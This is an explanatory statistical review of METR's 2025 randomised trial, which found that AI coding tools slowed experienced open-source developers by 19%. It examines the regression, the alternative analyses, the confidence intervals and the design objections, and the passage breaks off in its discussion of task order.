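# How robust is METR's finding that AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19%?

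## The trial and how the 19% figure was calculated

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit organisation that studies the capabilities of AI systems, published a randomised controlled trial of AI coding tools in July 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on their own software projects. Chance decided whether the programmers could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

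The 19% figure comes from 16 developers, and another reasonable analysis of the same data might give a different result. Researchers have to choose which hours to count, how to adjust for task size, and what kind of average to take. METR released its data, so others can test different choices. *Effect of AI on programming productivity* (Reinhart, 2025) presents the trial as an exercise for statistics students. Any reanalysis would only describe the effect of tools from early 2025, and METR (2026) thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026.

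### The design

Becker and colleagues wanted developers who knew their code well, and recruited them through professional networks, Reddit and emails to active open-source contributors on GitHub. On average, the 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years and contributed about 1,500 changes. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR stopped collecting work from three other developers and excluded their tasks from all results. Two worked on projects that had paused development, and the third had cheated extensively.

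Each developer began by listing tasks to work on, such as bugs to fix or features to add. Programmers call such a task an issue. METR asked for issues of two hours or less, with bigger jobs split up where possible. For every issue the developer then wrote down two forecasts, one of the time it would take with AI and one of the time without. Only after that did a simulated coin flip assign the issue to one of two conditions, AI-allowed or AI-disallowed. (For 25 early issues METR used a different randomisation scheme.)

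Developers in METR's trial listed their issues before each one was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. This order avoids a problem with earlier field experiments, which counted lines of code or finished tasks. AI can raise both counts without any more work getting done, for instance by producing wordier code.

Developers completed 136 AI-allowed issues and 110 AI-disallowed ones. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time (p = 0.10), so the slight imbalance is not alarming.

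On AI-allowed issues, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none, so the trial measures the effect of having AI available. On AI-disallowed issues, they could not use any generative AI, including autocomplete powered by language models, but could still use ordinary search engines. METR gave developers a short live training session and subscriptions to Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and an agent that can edit files and run commands. About 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. METR also examined screen recordings of 44 AI-allowed issues in detail. Developers used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 34% of these, the same model in its "thinking" mode on 25%, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 23%. They prompted no model on 16%. Developers finished most of the trial's issues in February and March 2025.

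The trial measured working time, which the developers reported themselves. They logged the active minutes they spent before submitting a change for code review, in which another developer on the project checks the work, and the minutes they spent on revisions afterwards. METR added the two figures together, leaving out time spent waiting for a reviewer. It paid the developers $150 an hour. It had considered paying bonuses for completed issues, but feared that developers would then split their work into smaller pieces or let quality fall.

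### The main regression

METR wanted to measure the average time with AI allowed divided by the average time with AI disallowed, minus one. A positive result is a slowdown and a negative result a speedup.

There are several ways to get at that number from 246 recorded times, and statisticians call each such rule an estimator. Becker and colleagues chose a regression, which fits an equation to the data so that the leftover errors are as small as possible (in the usual version, the sum of their squares). Their equation is:

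log T = a + b·AI + d·log(no-AI forecast) + error

*T* is the time an issue took. *AI* is 1 if the issue was randomly assigned to allow AI and 0 if it was not. The coefficient of interest, *b*, is the difference in the logarithm of time between issues with and without AI available, for the same forecast. The coefficient *d* describes how actual time grows with forecast time. If *d* were 1, an issue with double the forecast would take double the time. The constant *a* sets the overall level. The error is the remaining variation, such as the extra time spent on a bug that was harder to fix than it looked.

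Logarithms suit this kind of data for two reasons. First, most issues take an hour or two but a few take far longer, and *The Generalized Oaxaca-Blinder Estimator* (2020) notes that linear models typically fit such long-tailed outcomes better in logs. Second, a log model treats AI as changing the time for a half-hour fix and a five-hour feature by the same percentage, which is a more natural assumption than changing both by the same number of minutes.

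METR uses the forecast to reduce noise. Issues differ a lot in size, so some of the difference between the two conditions will reflect which issues happened to be assigned to each. *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data* (Lin, 2012) illustrates the idea with an old example from botany. A researcher wants the average surface area of a plant's leaves. Measuring area is slow but weighing is quick, so he weighs every leaf and measures the area of only a few. If those few are lighter than average, he adjusts his estimate upwards. The forecast serves the same purpose in METR's trial as leaf weight does in this example.

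The forecasts also predicted actual times fairly well. On AI-disallowed issues, the correlation between the two was 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. As a rule of thumb, controlling for a variable with that correlation removes about a third of the variance in the outcome, which improves precision about as much as adding 50% more issues. This is only approximate here, because the correlation is in minutes and the regression is in logs. Greater precision means a smaller standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary by chance if someone repeated the study.

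Adjusting for the forecasts does not introduce a bias of its own, because developers wrote them before the coin flip and the flip cannot have influenced them. Adjusting for something that happened after the flip could introduce bias. For example, suppose METR had compared issues with the same number of lines of code. If AI leads people to write longer code for the same job, that comparison would pair small AI-allowed jobs with larger AI-disallowed ones and make AI look faster than it is.

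The statistician David Freedman showed in 2008 that regression adjustment can introduce a small bias in small samples and, in some designs, make estimates less precise. Lin replies that in large enough samples these problems are minor or easy to fix, and that the loss of precision disappears when the two groups are the same size. METR's groups are nearly equal in size. Lin agrees with Freedman that researchers should show the unadjusted averages first, and Becker and colleagues report theirs.

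### From a coefficient to 19%

The estimate of *b* is about 0.174. Undoing the logarithm gives exp(0.174) ≈ 1.19, or 19% more time per issue. An issue that would have taken 100 minutes without AI takes about 119 with it. Output per hour would fall by about 16%, because 1 divided by 1.19 is about 0.84.

Random assignment guarantees that *b* estimates the difference in the average *logarithm* of time. Interpreting exp(*b*) as a ratio of average *times* also requires the errors to follow the same distribution in both conditions and at every size of forecast.

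Suppose, for example, that AI halves the time on half of all issues and doubles it on the rest. These changes cancel in logs, so *b* is zero and the regression shows no effect. But total time has risen by a quarter, since the average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25. If AI makes work more erratic in this way, exp(*b*) understates its effect on total hours.

Munroe, Newton and Shah (2026) explain in *Heterogeneous Elasticities, Aggregation, and Retransformation Bias* that a log regression describes the geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging logarithms and then converting back. The geometric mean is closer to the typical case, while the ordinary average follows the total. They re-estimated 50 results from leading economics journals, and in 19 of them the effect on the ordinary average differed significantly from the log regression's estimate.

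The condition seems reasonable for METR's data. Becker and colleagues state it explicitly and report that their diagnostic checks raised no concern. In the first version of the paper, they also said they had found no sign that the errors were more spread out for some issues than for others. Even if the condition fails, 19% would still be a fair estimate for the typical issue, though not necessarily for a developer's total hours.

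### Why the raw averages differ by 34%

Dividing the average time with AI allowed by the average time without it, with no regression, gives a larger slowdown of 34%. When Becker and colleagues ranked the issues in each condition from quickest to slowest, the AI-allowed issues took longer at nearly every point in the ranking, so a few outliers do not account for the gap.

They attribute the gap between 34% and 19% to chance. The randomisation happened to assign slightly harder issues to the AI-allowed group, where forecasts of completion time without AI averaged 116 minutes, compared with 106 in the other group. That difference has a p-value of 0.28, so it gives no reason to suspect the randomisation, but it still inflates the raw estimate of the slowdown.

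As a rough calculation, the AI-allowed issues were forecast to take about 1.09 times as long as the others (116 divided by 106), and dividing 1.34 by that ratio gives roughly 1.22. The remaining difference between 1.22 and 1.19 comes from averaging logarithms instead of minutes, which gives the longest issues less weight.

The calculation above is an illustration, not METR's own procedure. It assumes that actual time rises in strict proportion to the forecast and that the imbalance is a uniform 9%. But the median forecast was almost identical in the two conditions, which suggests that the extra difficulty was mainly in the longer issues. If so, the imbalance is smaller on the log scale, and switching from minutes to logs explains more of the gap than this calculation implies.

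The 34% figure is therefore a poor estimate of AI's effect, even though it requires the least statistical analysis, because it also includes a difference in task difficulty that the developers had recorded in advance. This doesn't show whether the result holds under other regressions.

### What developers and experts expected

The forecasts also recorded how much the developers expected AI to help. Across all 246 issues, they expected to need about 112 minutes on average without AI and 85 with it, a saving of 24%. After the trial, METR asked each developer how much AI had changed their times. Their answers, weighted by the number of issues each had completed, averaged a saving of 20%, so their estimate had changed little after months of first-hand experience.

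While the trial was still running, METR also described it to outside experts and asked them to predict the result. It offered them up to $50 for accurate predictions, or up to $100 for about a third of them.

| Who | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the coin flip | −24% |
| Developers, after the trial | −20% |
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
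| Measured, main regression | +19% |

The individual predictions behind those expert averages varied widely. According to the first version of the paper by Becker and colleagues, the economists' predictions ranged from 80% less time to 82% more. The machine-learning experts' most pessimistic prediction was no change.

The developers predicted fairly well which issues would take longer (the correlation was 0.59), but they were wrong about the direction of AI's effect.

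METR reports a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39% for the 19% slowdown. If the model's assumptions hold, intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The lower end is close to zero, but all four expectations in the table are far below it. For that reason, METR (2025), in an account of how it presented the findings, called the message that people misjudge their speedup from AI "much more robust" than the message that AI slows developers down. METR considered leading with the misjudgement but put the slowdown in the title of its main chart, because it trusted the measurement and thought that playing it down would be misleading if its own views about AI turned out to be wrong.

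## Re-analyses with other estimators, outcomes and exclusions

Becker and colleagues repeated their analysis in about a dozen ways, changing the formula, the measure of time, or the set of issues and developers. Every version with a published figure still showed a slowdown. The table lists the main versions.

| Analysis | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Main regression | +19% |
| Ratio of average times | +34% |
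| Length of screen recordings (recorded issues only) | +25% |
| Self-reported time on the same recorded issues | +24% |
| Unreviewed issues: one extra hour if AI-allowed, none if AI-disallowed | +23% |
| Unreviewed issues: one extra hour if AI-disallowed, none if AI-allowed | +14% |
| Without the 25 issues randomised differently | +20% |
| Only developers using comparable code editors in both conditions | +24% |
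| Only developers who finished all their AI-disallowed issues | +42% |
| Only developers who finished all their AI-allowed issues | +21% |
| Only developers who finished everything | +21% |

### Other estimators

The main regression uses logarithms and adjusts for the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI. Becker and colleagues tried four other formulas to check whether the slowdown depended on either choice.

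The ratio of average times uses neither logarithms nor forecasts. It gives the 34% discussed earlier, which includes a chance difference in task difficulty.

A second alternative keeps the logarithms but drops the forecast, leaving AI as the only explanatory variable. This regression is still valid because of random assignment, but its estimate is noisier. It is a check on whether the forecast adjustment itself is producing the slowdown.

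Another version adjusts for the developer's forecast of how long the issue would take with AI, instead of without it. Developers made both forecasts before the coin flip. The two groups were slightly closer on the with-AI forecast, which averaged 87 minutes for AI-allowed issues and 82 for the rest, so adjusting for it should remove slightly less of the raw gap.

The remaining version adds developer fixed effects to the main regression, replacing the single constant *a* with a separate constant for each of the 16 developers. The regression then compares each person's AI-allowed issues with the same person's AI-disallowed issues. The coin flips split some developers' issues unevenly. One developer completed nine AI-allowed issues and two AI-disallowed ones, while another completed eight and twelve. Without fixed effects, the regression would count some overruns as an effect of AI if the people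 with many AI-allowed issues also tended to overrun their forecasts.

Becker and colleagues describe the results of all four as similar to the main estimate. They left fixed effects out of the main regression because who did the work explains very little of the variation in time beyond what the forecasts already explain.

The 34% estimate is nearly double the 19% estimate, so "similar" is a generous description, but both show a slowdown.

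### Other measures of time

Developers reported their own hours, possibly inaccurately. If they overstated their time on every issue by the same percentage, the estimated slowdown would not change. Misreporting could create a false slowdown only if the errors differed between issues where AI was allowed and issues where it wasn't, for example if developers counted time spent on something else while an AI model was generating code.

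Most developers recorded their screens as they worked, so METR could use the length of the recordings instead of self-reported times. This gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from self-reported times on the same issues. The 24% is the right baseline, rather than the overall 19%, because only some issues had recordings and those may have had a larger slowdown for other reasons.

The agreement is good evidence against misreporting on the recorded issues. But many developers did not record small changes they made after a review. The recordings also include idle time, which developers were supposed to leave out of their logs and which made up a somewhat larger share of AI-allowed work.

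When the trial ended, 27 issues had not gone through code review, so their revision time was missing. METR filled in, or imputed, the average for each condition, which was 15 minutes for AI-allowed issues and 9 minutes for AI-disallowed ones. The 27 issues were balanced between the conditions and had similar forecasts.

Becker and colleagues tested how much the assumed values mattered by trying two extremes. One gave every unreviewed AI-allowed issue an hour of revisions and every unreviewed AI-disallowed issue none, and the other did the reverse. They report slowdowns of "14% and 23%", respectively.

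That order must be a mistake. Adding an hour to AI-allowed issues while taking time off the others can only make AI look slower, so the first alternative should give the larger figure. As a rough check, if the 27 issues split evenly between conditions and each took about two hours in total, the first alternative gives a slowdown of about 24% and the second about 13%. These are close to the published figures when swapped, as they are in the table above. Becker and colleagues printed the same order in the first version of their paper. The mistake does not affect their conclusion, since both figures are slowdowns.

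Reinhart's guide to the public data lists revision time as a variable that METR collected only from halfway through the trial, but this note is probably on the wrong row. If it were correct, METR would have had to fill in values for over a hundred issues, which would be a more serious problem. Becker and colleagues mention a halfway start only for developers' ratings of how familiar each issue's type of task was and how much outside documentation it would need. Reinhart's guide attaches the note to the familiarity rating and to revision time, but not to the documentation rating.

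Revisions after review account for little of the slowdown. Issues took two hours on average and the raw averages differ by 34%, which works out to roughly 135 minutes with AI allowed and 101 without. Only 6 of those 34 extra minutes came after review, and that difference is not statistically significant.

### Leaving out issues and developers

METR assigned 25 early issues by block randomisation, which randomises issues in batches to keep the conditions balanced. It abandoned the method because developers' lists of issues were too short. Without these 25 issues, the slowdown is 20%.

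Some developers used Cursor when AI was allowed and a different editor, with their own shortcuts and settings, when it was not. An unfamiliar editor could slow someone down even if the AI helped. But among developers who used comparable editors in both conditions, the slowdown was 24%, so switching editors is unlikely to be the cause.

Beginners' mistakes with AI tools could also have inflated the measured slowdown. Becker and colleagues repeated the analysis without each developer's first AI-allowed issues, excluding up to the first eight, and found a similar slowdown each time.

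**Unfinished issues.** Developers promised to complete every issue after learning whether they could use AI on it, but some ran out of time. Three developers left seven AI-disallowed issues unfinished, and four left six AI-allowed issues unfinished. If developers skipped hard issues when they couldn't use AI, the AI-disallowed issues they completed would be unusually easy, which could produce a false slowdown.

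Excluding everyone who left any issue unfinished gives a slowdown of 21%, which is reassuringly close to 19%. Excluding only those who left AI-disallowed issues unfinished gives 42%, which is harder to explain. The developers who remain in the second analysis include everyone who remains in the first, plus one to four others. If those others supplied a third of the second analysis's data, they would need to have taken nearly twice as long with AI allowed to raise the estimate from 21% to 42%. The three developers excluded from the second analysis would then have to bring the estimate back down to 19%. If they supplied a fifth of all the data, AI would need to have cut their times by about 40%.

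Differences that large are possible with so few people. The 42% could also be a misprint, though it appears in both versions of the paper. If it is correct, the choice of a handful of developers can more than double the estimate.

Developers also deliberately dropped 24 issues, including 11 that were too hard to implement, five that were no longer relevant, and three that someone else had already completed. The developers told METR that whether AI was allowed had not influenced which issues they dropped, and METR found no sign that it had when it reviewed the issues. This is weaker evidence than a re-analysis. The trial ended with 26 fewer AI-disallowed issues than AI-allowed ones. Chance could easily produce that gap, but so could developers giving up more often when they had no AI. Adjusting for forecasts would not remove any resulting bias, because the forecasts would have missed the difficulty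 of issues that proved too hard.

If all 11 of the too-hard issues were AI-disallowed, and each would have taken three times as long as a typical issue with the same forecast, including them would reduce the slowdown from 19% to about 8%. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic.

**Breaking the rules.** These analyses all leave out the three developers whose work METR had already excluded, one of them for cheating. Among the remaining developers, METR found AI use in 3 of 54 labelled recordings of issues where AI was not allowed, about 6%. At least one case looked accidental.

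Developers occasionally used AI on issues where it was disallowed, and in 16% of AI-allowed recordings they never prompted a model. Both make the two conditions more alike, which would tend to hide an effect of AI. If 84% of AI-allowed issues and 6% of AI-disallowed ones involved AI, actual use differed by 78 percentage points. Dividing the regression coefficient by 0.78 gives a slowdown of about 25% from using AI, compared with 19% from having it available. This correction is approximate. It ignores AI autocomplete, which developers used on most AI-allowed issues, and the percentages may not be typical because METR labelled shorter recordings first.

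### Experience with Cursor

Most of the developers were new to Cursor, and many readers suspected that they were still learning it. Becker and colleagues found similar slowdowns for developers with and without previous Cursor experience. They also grouped issues by the developer's total hours of Cursor use at that point, including hours before the trial. More experience made little difference across the first 50 hours. Issues done after 50 hours showed a speedup of about 25%, but they all came from one developer.

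The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) cited that developer's result to support his view that AI tools have a steep learning curve and that most participants in the trial were still learning to use them. Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, also mentioned the developer, but noted that it is hard to tell "faster with AI" from "slower without AI". Nate Rush, one of the trial's two lead authors, had made the same point in a reply that Willison quotes. Heavy users may get worse at programming without AI, which would make AI look more helpful even if their work with it had not improved.

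After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and adding their issues to the group with over 50 hours of Cursor experience changes that group's estimated speedup from about 25% to roughly zero. Becker and colleagues disclosed this in a footnote but left their chart unchanged because they wanted to treat all developers' answers the same way.

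The corrected result is weak evidence for any claim about learning curves because it comes from two experienced users, one faster with AI and one slower. Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to acquire, but said the trial could not show whether this was so.

### Where the slowdown was larger or smaller

Becker and colleagues also checked whether AI's effect varied with the kind of work. For each comparison, they added terms to the main regression that let the effect differ between groups of issues.

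The slowdown was larger on familiar types of tasks and on issues that developers expected to complete mostly from memory. These results cover only the later half of the issues, for which METR had collected the ratings. Developers also had some idea of where AI would help. The slowdown shrank steadily as the time they predicted AI would save grew, and AI did not slow them down on issues where they predicted savings of a third or more.

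Another comparison suggests that the slowdown did not arise because developers did more work on each issue when they had AI. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their issues had a smaller slowdown than those who said it had not, the opposite of what one would expect if extra work explained the result. This comparison relies on developers' own impressions, however. Developers did write 47% more code per forecast hour on AI-allowed issues, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and longer code does not necessarily do more.

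Becker and colleagues also asked developers whether being in a study had led them to use AI more than they normally would, and several said it sometimes had. In the text, the researchers report no clear difference in slowdown between these developers and the rest, but in the chart caption they describe a greater slowdown among developers who were experimenting or using AI as much as possible. If the caption is right, part of the 19% slowdown may come from taking part in the trial.

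The authors warn that they had too little data to draw firm conclusions about any of these groups. When they estimated the effect separately by the month work began, the confidence intervals for January and May reached around 1,800%. Still, the patterns for familiarity and predicted savings are plausible, and they suggest that 19% is an average over issues where AI had different effects. A trial with fewer familiar tasks might have found a smaller slowdown with the same tools.

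### How much depends on individual developers

Twelve of the 16 developers were slower with AI allowed, according to individual estimates. If AI made no difference and each developer were equally likely to come out faster or slower, 12 or more would come out slower about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence that the slowdown was widespread. The individual estimates are very noisy, since developers completed between 2 and 28 issues each, and the one with two issues had only one in each condition.

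A more direct test would be to remove one developer at a time and rerun the regression. Nobody appears to have published this for the original trial, even though the data are public. Reinhart suggests that students try a related exercise, fitting a model in which the effect of AI varies by developer, but gives no results.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, analysed data from METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, with a model that treats each developer's effect as a variation around a common average. This keeps developers with only a few issues from producing extreme estimates. The estimated average speedup was 7%, and the largest for any developer was 25%. The analysis does not show which developers drove the 19% slowdown in the first trial, but the same method would work on that trial's data.

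Judging roughly by issue counts, no single developer is likely to be responsible for the direction of the result. The busiest developer completed 28 of the 246 issues, or about 11%, and could alone account for the whole slowdown only by taking more than four times as long with AI allowed. Removing one developer could still change the size of the slowdown by several percentage points, and the lower end of the confidence interval is only 2%.

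The re-analyses all use the same 246 issues or a subset of them, so they are not independent confirmations of the slowdown. If the AI-allowed issues happened to run into more unexpected problems, such as bugs that were harder than they looked, the slowdown would appear with any reasonable formula and with either measure of time. No further re-analysis of these data can rule that out, but the agreement so far makes it unlikely that METR's analytical choices produced the slowdown.

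## What the confidence interval and 16 developers allow

The analyses of METR's 246 issues agree on a slowdown, but chance could still have produced it. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% slowdown to a 39% slowdown, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a serious loss of time. The interval's reliability depends on how METR calculated it and on whether a trial with 16 developers and 246 issues counts as small or fairly large.

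### From the interval back to the noise

The main regression uses logarithms. Becker and colleagues calculate the interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the estimated coefficient, then converting both ends into percentages. Reversing these steps recovers the standard error. The interval's ends, 1.02 and 1.39, have logarithms of 0.020 and 0.329, and dividing the difference of 0.309 by twice 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.079. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, re-ran the regression on METR's public data and got 0.080.

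The coefficient is therefore about 2.2 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. If AI made no difference, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero, in either direction, about 3% of the time.

The standard error is this large mainly because programming is unpredictable. After adjusting for the forecasts, Lijo finds that the leftover variation in log time has a standard deviation of 0.66 for AI-allowed issues and 0.60 for the others. An issue one standard deviation above its prediction took nearly twice as long as predicted. Averaging over 136 issues in one group and 110 in the other shrinks this noise a lot, and the textbook formula for independent issues gives:

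√(0.66²/136 + 0.60²/110) ≈ 0.08

This matches the published figure, even though the formula ignores the fact that the same 16 people did all the work.

### How METR calculated the standard error

The first version of the paper, dated 12 July 2025, used the simplest standard error, which assumes that the noise is equally large on every issue. Becker and colleagues said that the intervals had almost the same width without this assumption. They did not report intervals that allowed for similarities among the same developer's issues.

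Becker and colleagues revised the paper later that month and now used HC3 standard errors by default, which let the noise differ from issue to issue. These standard errors are calculated from the gaps between each issue's actual time and the time the regression predicted. HC3 enlarges the gaps for issues with unusual forecasts, because such issues pull the regression line towards them and so make its predictions for them look more accurate than they really are.

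The revision also added a chart comparing several other methods:

- **Clustered standard errors** combine each developer's errors before measuring their spread. If one person's AI-allowed issues all overran for the same reason, the method treats this as one piece of bad luck instead of nine or ten.
- **CR2 and CR3** are corrected versions of clustering. With few developers, ordinary clustered errors tend to be too small, because the regression has already fitted itself to those same people.
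- **A two-stage bootstrap** draws 16 developers at random from the original 16, allowing repeats, and then draws issues from each developer in the same way. It re-estimates the effect on many such artificial samples and sees how much the answer moves.

Becker and colleagues report that the clustered and corrected standard errors give similar results and that the bootstrap gives "somewhat wider" intervals. The main interval would reach zero if it were only 10% wider on the log scale, so the bootstrap interval may well include zero. But this kind of bootstrap tends to overstate uncertainty, because redrawing the developers already captures the chance variation in each person's issues, and redrawing the issues counts it again.

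In *Are developers finally out of a job*, the machine-learning researcher Recht (2025) wanted METR to release a simple file listing developers, conditions and times so that others could run their own checks. METR's public data include all three, and Lijo used the data to calculate the intervals below.

| Analysis | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main regression, clustered by developer | +18.8% | +1.6% to +39.0% |
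| Main regression, jackknife | +18.8% | −0.2% to +41.6% |
| Log regression without forecasts, jackknife | +23.0% | +0.8% to +50.0% |
| Ratio of average times, adjusted for forecasts, jackknife | +24.0% | +0.4% to +53.2% |
| Ratio of average times, unadjusted, jackknife | +33.7% | +8.7% to +64.4% |

Lijo describes the clustered interval in the first row as the one METR published, but Becker and colleagues say their default is HC3. The clustered interval rounds to METR's +2% to +39%, so the discrepancy has no practical effect.

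A jackknife leaves out one developer at a time, re-estimates the effect, and calculates a standard error from the variation among the 16 estimates. Lijo's jackknife interval for the main regression just includes zero, mostly because of a larger multiplier rather than a larger standard error. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.082, barely above 0.080, but Lijo multiplies it by 2.13 instead of the usual 1.96 because a standard error estimated from 16 people is itself uncertain. With 1.96, the interval would run from about +1% to +40%.

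Lijo also tested the methods on simulated trials with 16 workers and 15 tasks each, in which AI's effect varied considerably between workers. Intervals from resampling individual tasks contained the true value only 88% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Resampling whole workers raised this to 91%, and the jackknife with the larger multiplier reached 95%. The simulation measured the ratio of average times, so its results don't transfer perfectly to the main regression, but they are a good reason to prefer the jackknife interval. The practical difference is small, because a lower end of −0.2% is almost the same evidence as a lower end of +1.6%, although only the second is statistically significant.

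The jackknife also helps show whether one developer drove the result. Lijo does not list the 16 separate estimates, but the standard error limits how far apart they can be. By a rough calculation, leaving out one developer typically moves the estimate by two or three percentage points. Even if one developer accounted for all the variation, leaving that person out would lower the slowdown only to about 9%. The trial would therefore still show a slowdown whichever developer was left out, though it might not be statistically significant.

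Measured by the adjusted ratio of average times, which reflects total hours, the slowdown is 24% rather than 19% because times varied a little more when AI was allowed. That extra variation could easily be chance. A rough calculation that assumes normally distributed errors suggests that a difference in spread between 0.66 and 0.60 would arise about 30% of the time in groups of this size. Lijo finds little evidence that the slowdown depended on how long an issue was expected to take.

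### 246 issues or 16 people

METR randomised issues rather than people, so each developer worked both with and without AI. A developer who is always slow, or always forecasts too optimistically, tends to be so in both conditions, so most of the effect on the comparison cancels out. If METR had instead let eight developers use AI and forbidden it to the other eight, the comparison would have mixed AI's effect with differences between the two groups. METR notes that randomising by developer gives a study less power to detect an effect.

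Variation in how AI affects different developers doesn't cancel out. Suppose AI's effect varied between developers with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, which is a factor of about 1.5 between developers one standard deviation above and below the average. If each developer did the same number of issues, the standard error for developers in general would rise from 0.08 to about 0.094, and the interval would run from −1% to +43%.

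The clustered standard error should reflect variation of that size, and it was only 0.080, which is mildly reassuring. But a standard error estimated from 16 people can easily be off by nearly a fifth, so the data cannot rule out such variation.

Becker and colleagues defend their default of not clustering standard errors by developer in a footnote, citing work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues. METR randomly assigned the condition for each issue but did not choose the developers at random. Becker and colleagues write that Abadie's group does not necessarily recommend clustering by developer in that situation, even if one developer's issues resemble one another. They add that clustering is appropriate for anyone willing to treat the developers as a random sample.

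The argument is sound, but it narrows what the interval means. Without clustering, the interval covers the uncertainty from random assignment but not from which developers were recruited, so it describes AI's effect only on these 16 people and their issues. Applying the 19% to experienced open-source developers in general requires the clustered interval and the assumption that the 16 are typical. Of the 51 developers who filled in METR's interest survey, METR selected about 20 who had contributed enough to their projects and were able to take part, and several of those dropped out early. A group formed this way might be unusual, and no standard error can correct for that.

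For METR's data the choice of method barely changes the numbers, so the dispute is mainly about whom the result describes.

Even for these 16 people, an average slowdown doesn't show how often AI helped. Each issue was done only once, so nobody knows how long it would have taken under the other condition. Suppose three issues took 1, 2 and 3 hours without AI, and three similar ones took 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1 hours with it. AI might have slowed every issue by six minutes. Or it might have cut the 2-hour issue to 1.1 hours and the 3-hour issue to 2.1 hours, while lengthening the 1-hour issue to 3.1 hours, in which case it helped with two of the three. Lijo calculates that METR's data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of issues.

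### Why a significant result may be too large

A trial with a standard error of 0.08 can reliably detect only large effects. Lijo calculates that the true slowdown would have to be about 25% for METR's design to find a significant result 80% of the time. Detecting a 10% slowdown equally reliably would take about 1,350 issues and, if the number of developers grew in proportion, nearly 90 developers instead of 16.

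Suppose the true slowdown was 10% rather than 19%, or 0.095 on the log scale. With a standard error of 0.08, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 × 0.08 = 0.157 from zero to be statistically significant. That is a slowdown of about 17%, so an accurate estimate of 10% would never be significant. A trial like METR's would produce a significant slowdown about 22% of the time, and those significant estimates would average roughly 22%, more than double the true slowdown.

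The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this overstatement a type M (magnitude) error, and a significant result in the wrong direction a type S (sign) error. If the true slowdown were 10%, fewer than 1 in 200 significant results would be type S errors. If it were only 2%, about a quarter of significant results would show a speedup.

This is a reason to suspect that 19% is too high, but not proof. Estimates are too large on average only when significance decides which ones people hear about. METR ran the trial to track whether AI was speeding up software work, so it would have had good reason to publish a speedup or an unclear result too. If it would have published any result, its estimate would not be too high on average. But a trial that found no clear effect would probably have received much less public attention.

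By the same arithmetic, even if the true slowdown were exactly 19%, an identical trial would find a statistically significant slowdown a little less than 60% of the time. A second trial that failed to reach significance would therefore be weak evidence against the first.

### What other trials might have found

The confidence interval reflects only chance variation within one trial. It doesn't account for the possibility that the same tools would have a different true effect with different projects, training or developers.

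One way to allow for it is to suppose that true effects vary from study to study around some average. What we can infer about that average from METR's trial depends on how much the effects vary. The calculation below uses no prior view of the average effect and tries four levels of variation. In the third row, for example, about two-thirds of studies would have true effects within roughly 20% of the average.

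| Assumed standard deviation between studies (log scale) | 95% range for the average effect | Probability that the average effect is a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2% to +39% | 98% |
| 0.1 | −8% to +53% | 91% |
| 0.2 | −22% to +81% | 79% |
| 0.3 | −35% to +118% | 71% |

The estimate for METR's own trial is still a 19% slowdown. But even moderate variation in the effect makes that trial a poor guide to how AI tools changed developers' speed elsewhere in early 2025.

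The weakness of this approach is that a single trial can't show how much results vary between studies. Every row of the table uses the same data, so the rows differ only because of the assumption in the left-hand column. Someone who assumes a large spread will conclude that the trial is weak evidence about other settings, whatever its result.

Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which AI tools sped up artificial programming tasks by 56% and 21%. Those results are so far from a 19% slowdown that a standard deviation of 0.3 looks, if anything, too low. Some of the gap must come from the choice of tasks, since one of the experiments asked people to write a very basic web server. Trials more like METR's would probably vary less.

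### The gap between expectation and result

The evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect is much stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The estimated 19% slowdown is only about 2.2 standard errors from zero, but it is more than five from the 24% speedup developers forecast and about five from the 20% speedup they reported afterwards. The last two comparisons ignore the slight uncertainty in the developers' own figures. Even an interval twice as wide on the log scale would extend only to a speedup of about 13%, short of what they forecast or reported.

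In its August 2025 account of how it presented the trial, METR drew the same distinction and added that it expected the misjudgement to hold in more settings than the slowdown. It still headlined the slowdown, partly because it thought a result somewhat at odds with its own earlier research was especially important to report plainly. That research had found that AI systems could complete increasingly long tasks.

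## Objections to the design, and the repeat experiment

Several criticisms of METR's trial concern what developers did between the random assignment of tasks and logging their hours. Re-analysing the 246 recorded times cannot settle these criticisms, because any bias would already be in the times. METR's second trial is hard to compare with the first because the tools, the pay and the choice of tasks had all changed.

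### Task order

Becker and colleagues usually randomised several of a developer's issues at once. The developer then chose which to do first, and sometimes worked on more than one at a time. Recht objected to this the day after METR released the trial. People tire as they work through tasks and get faster with a new tool after using it a few times, so the order of tasks can affect how long each one takes.

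Suppose AI makes no difference, and every issue takes a developer 60 minutes when fresh and 72 minutes when tired. The developer does half the issues in each state, but prefers to do the AI-disallowed ones while fresh.

| AI-disallowed issues done fresh | AI-allowed issues done fresh | Average without AI | Average with AI | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 66 min | 66 min | 0% |
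| 75% | 25% | 63 min | 69 min | +10% |
| 100% | 0% | 60 min | 72 min | +20% |

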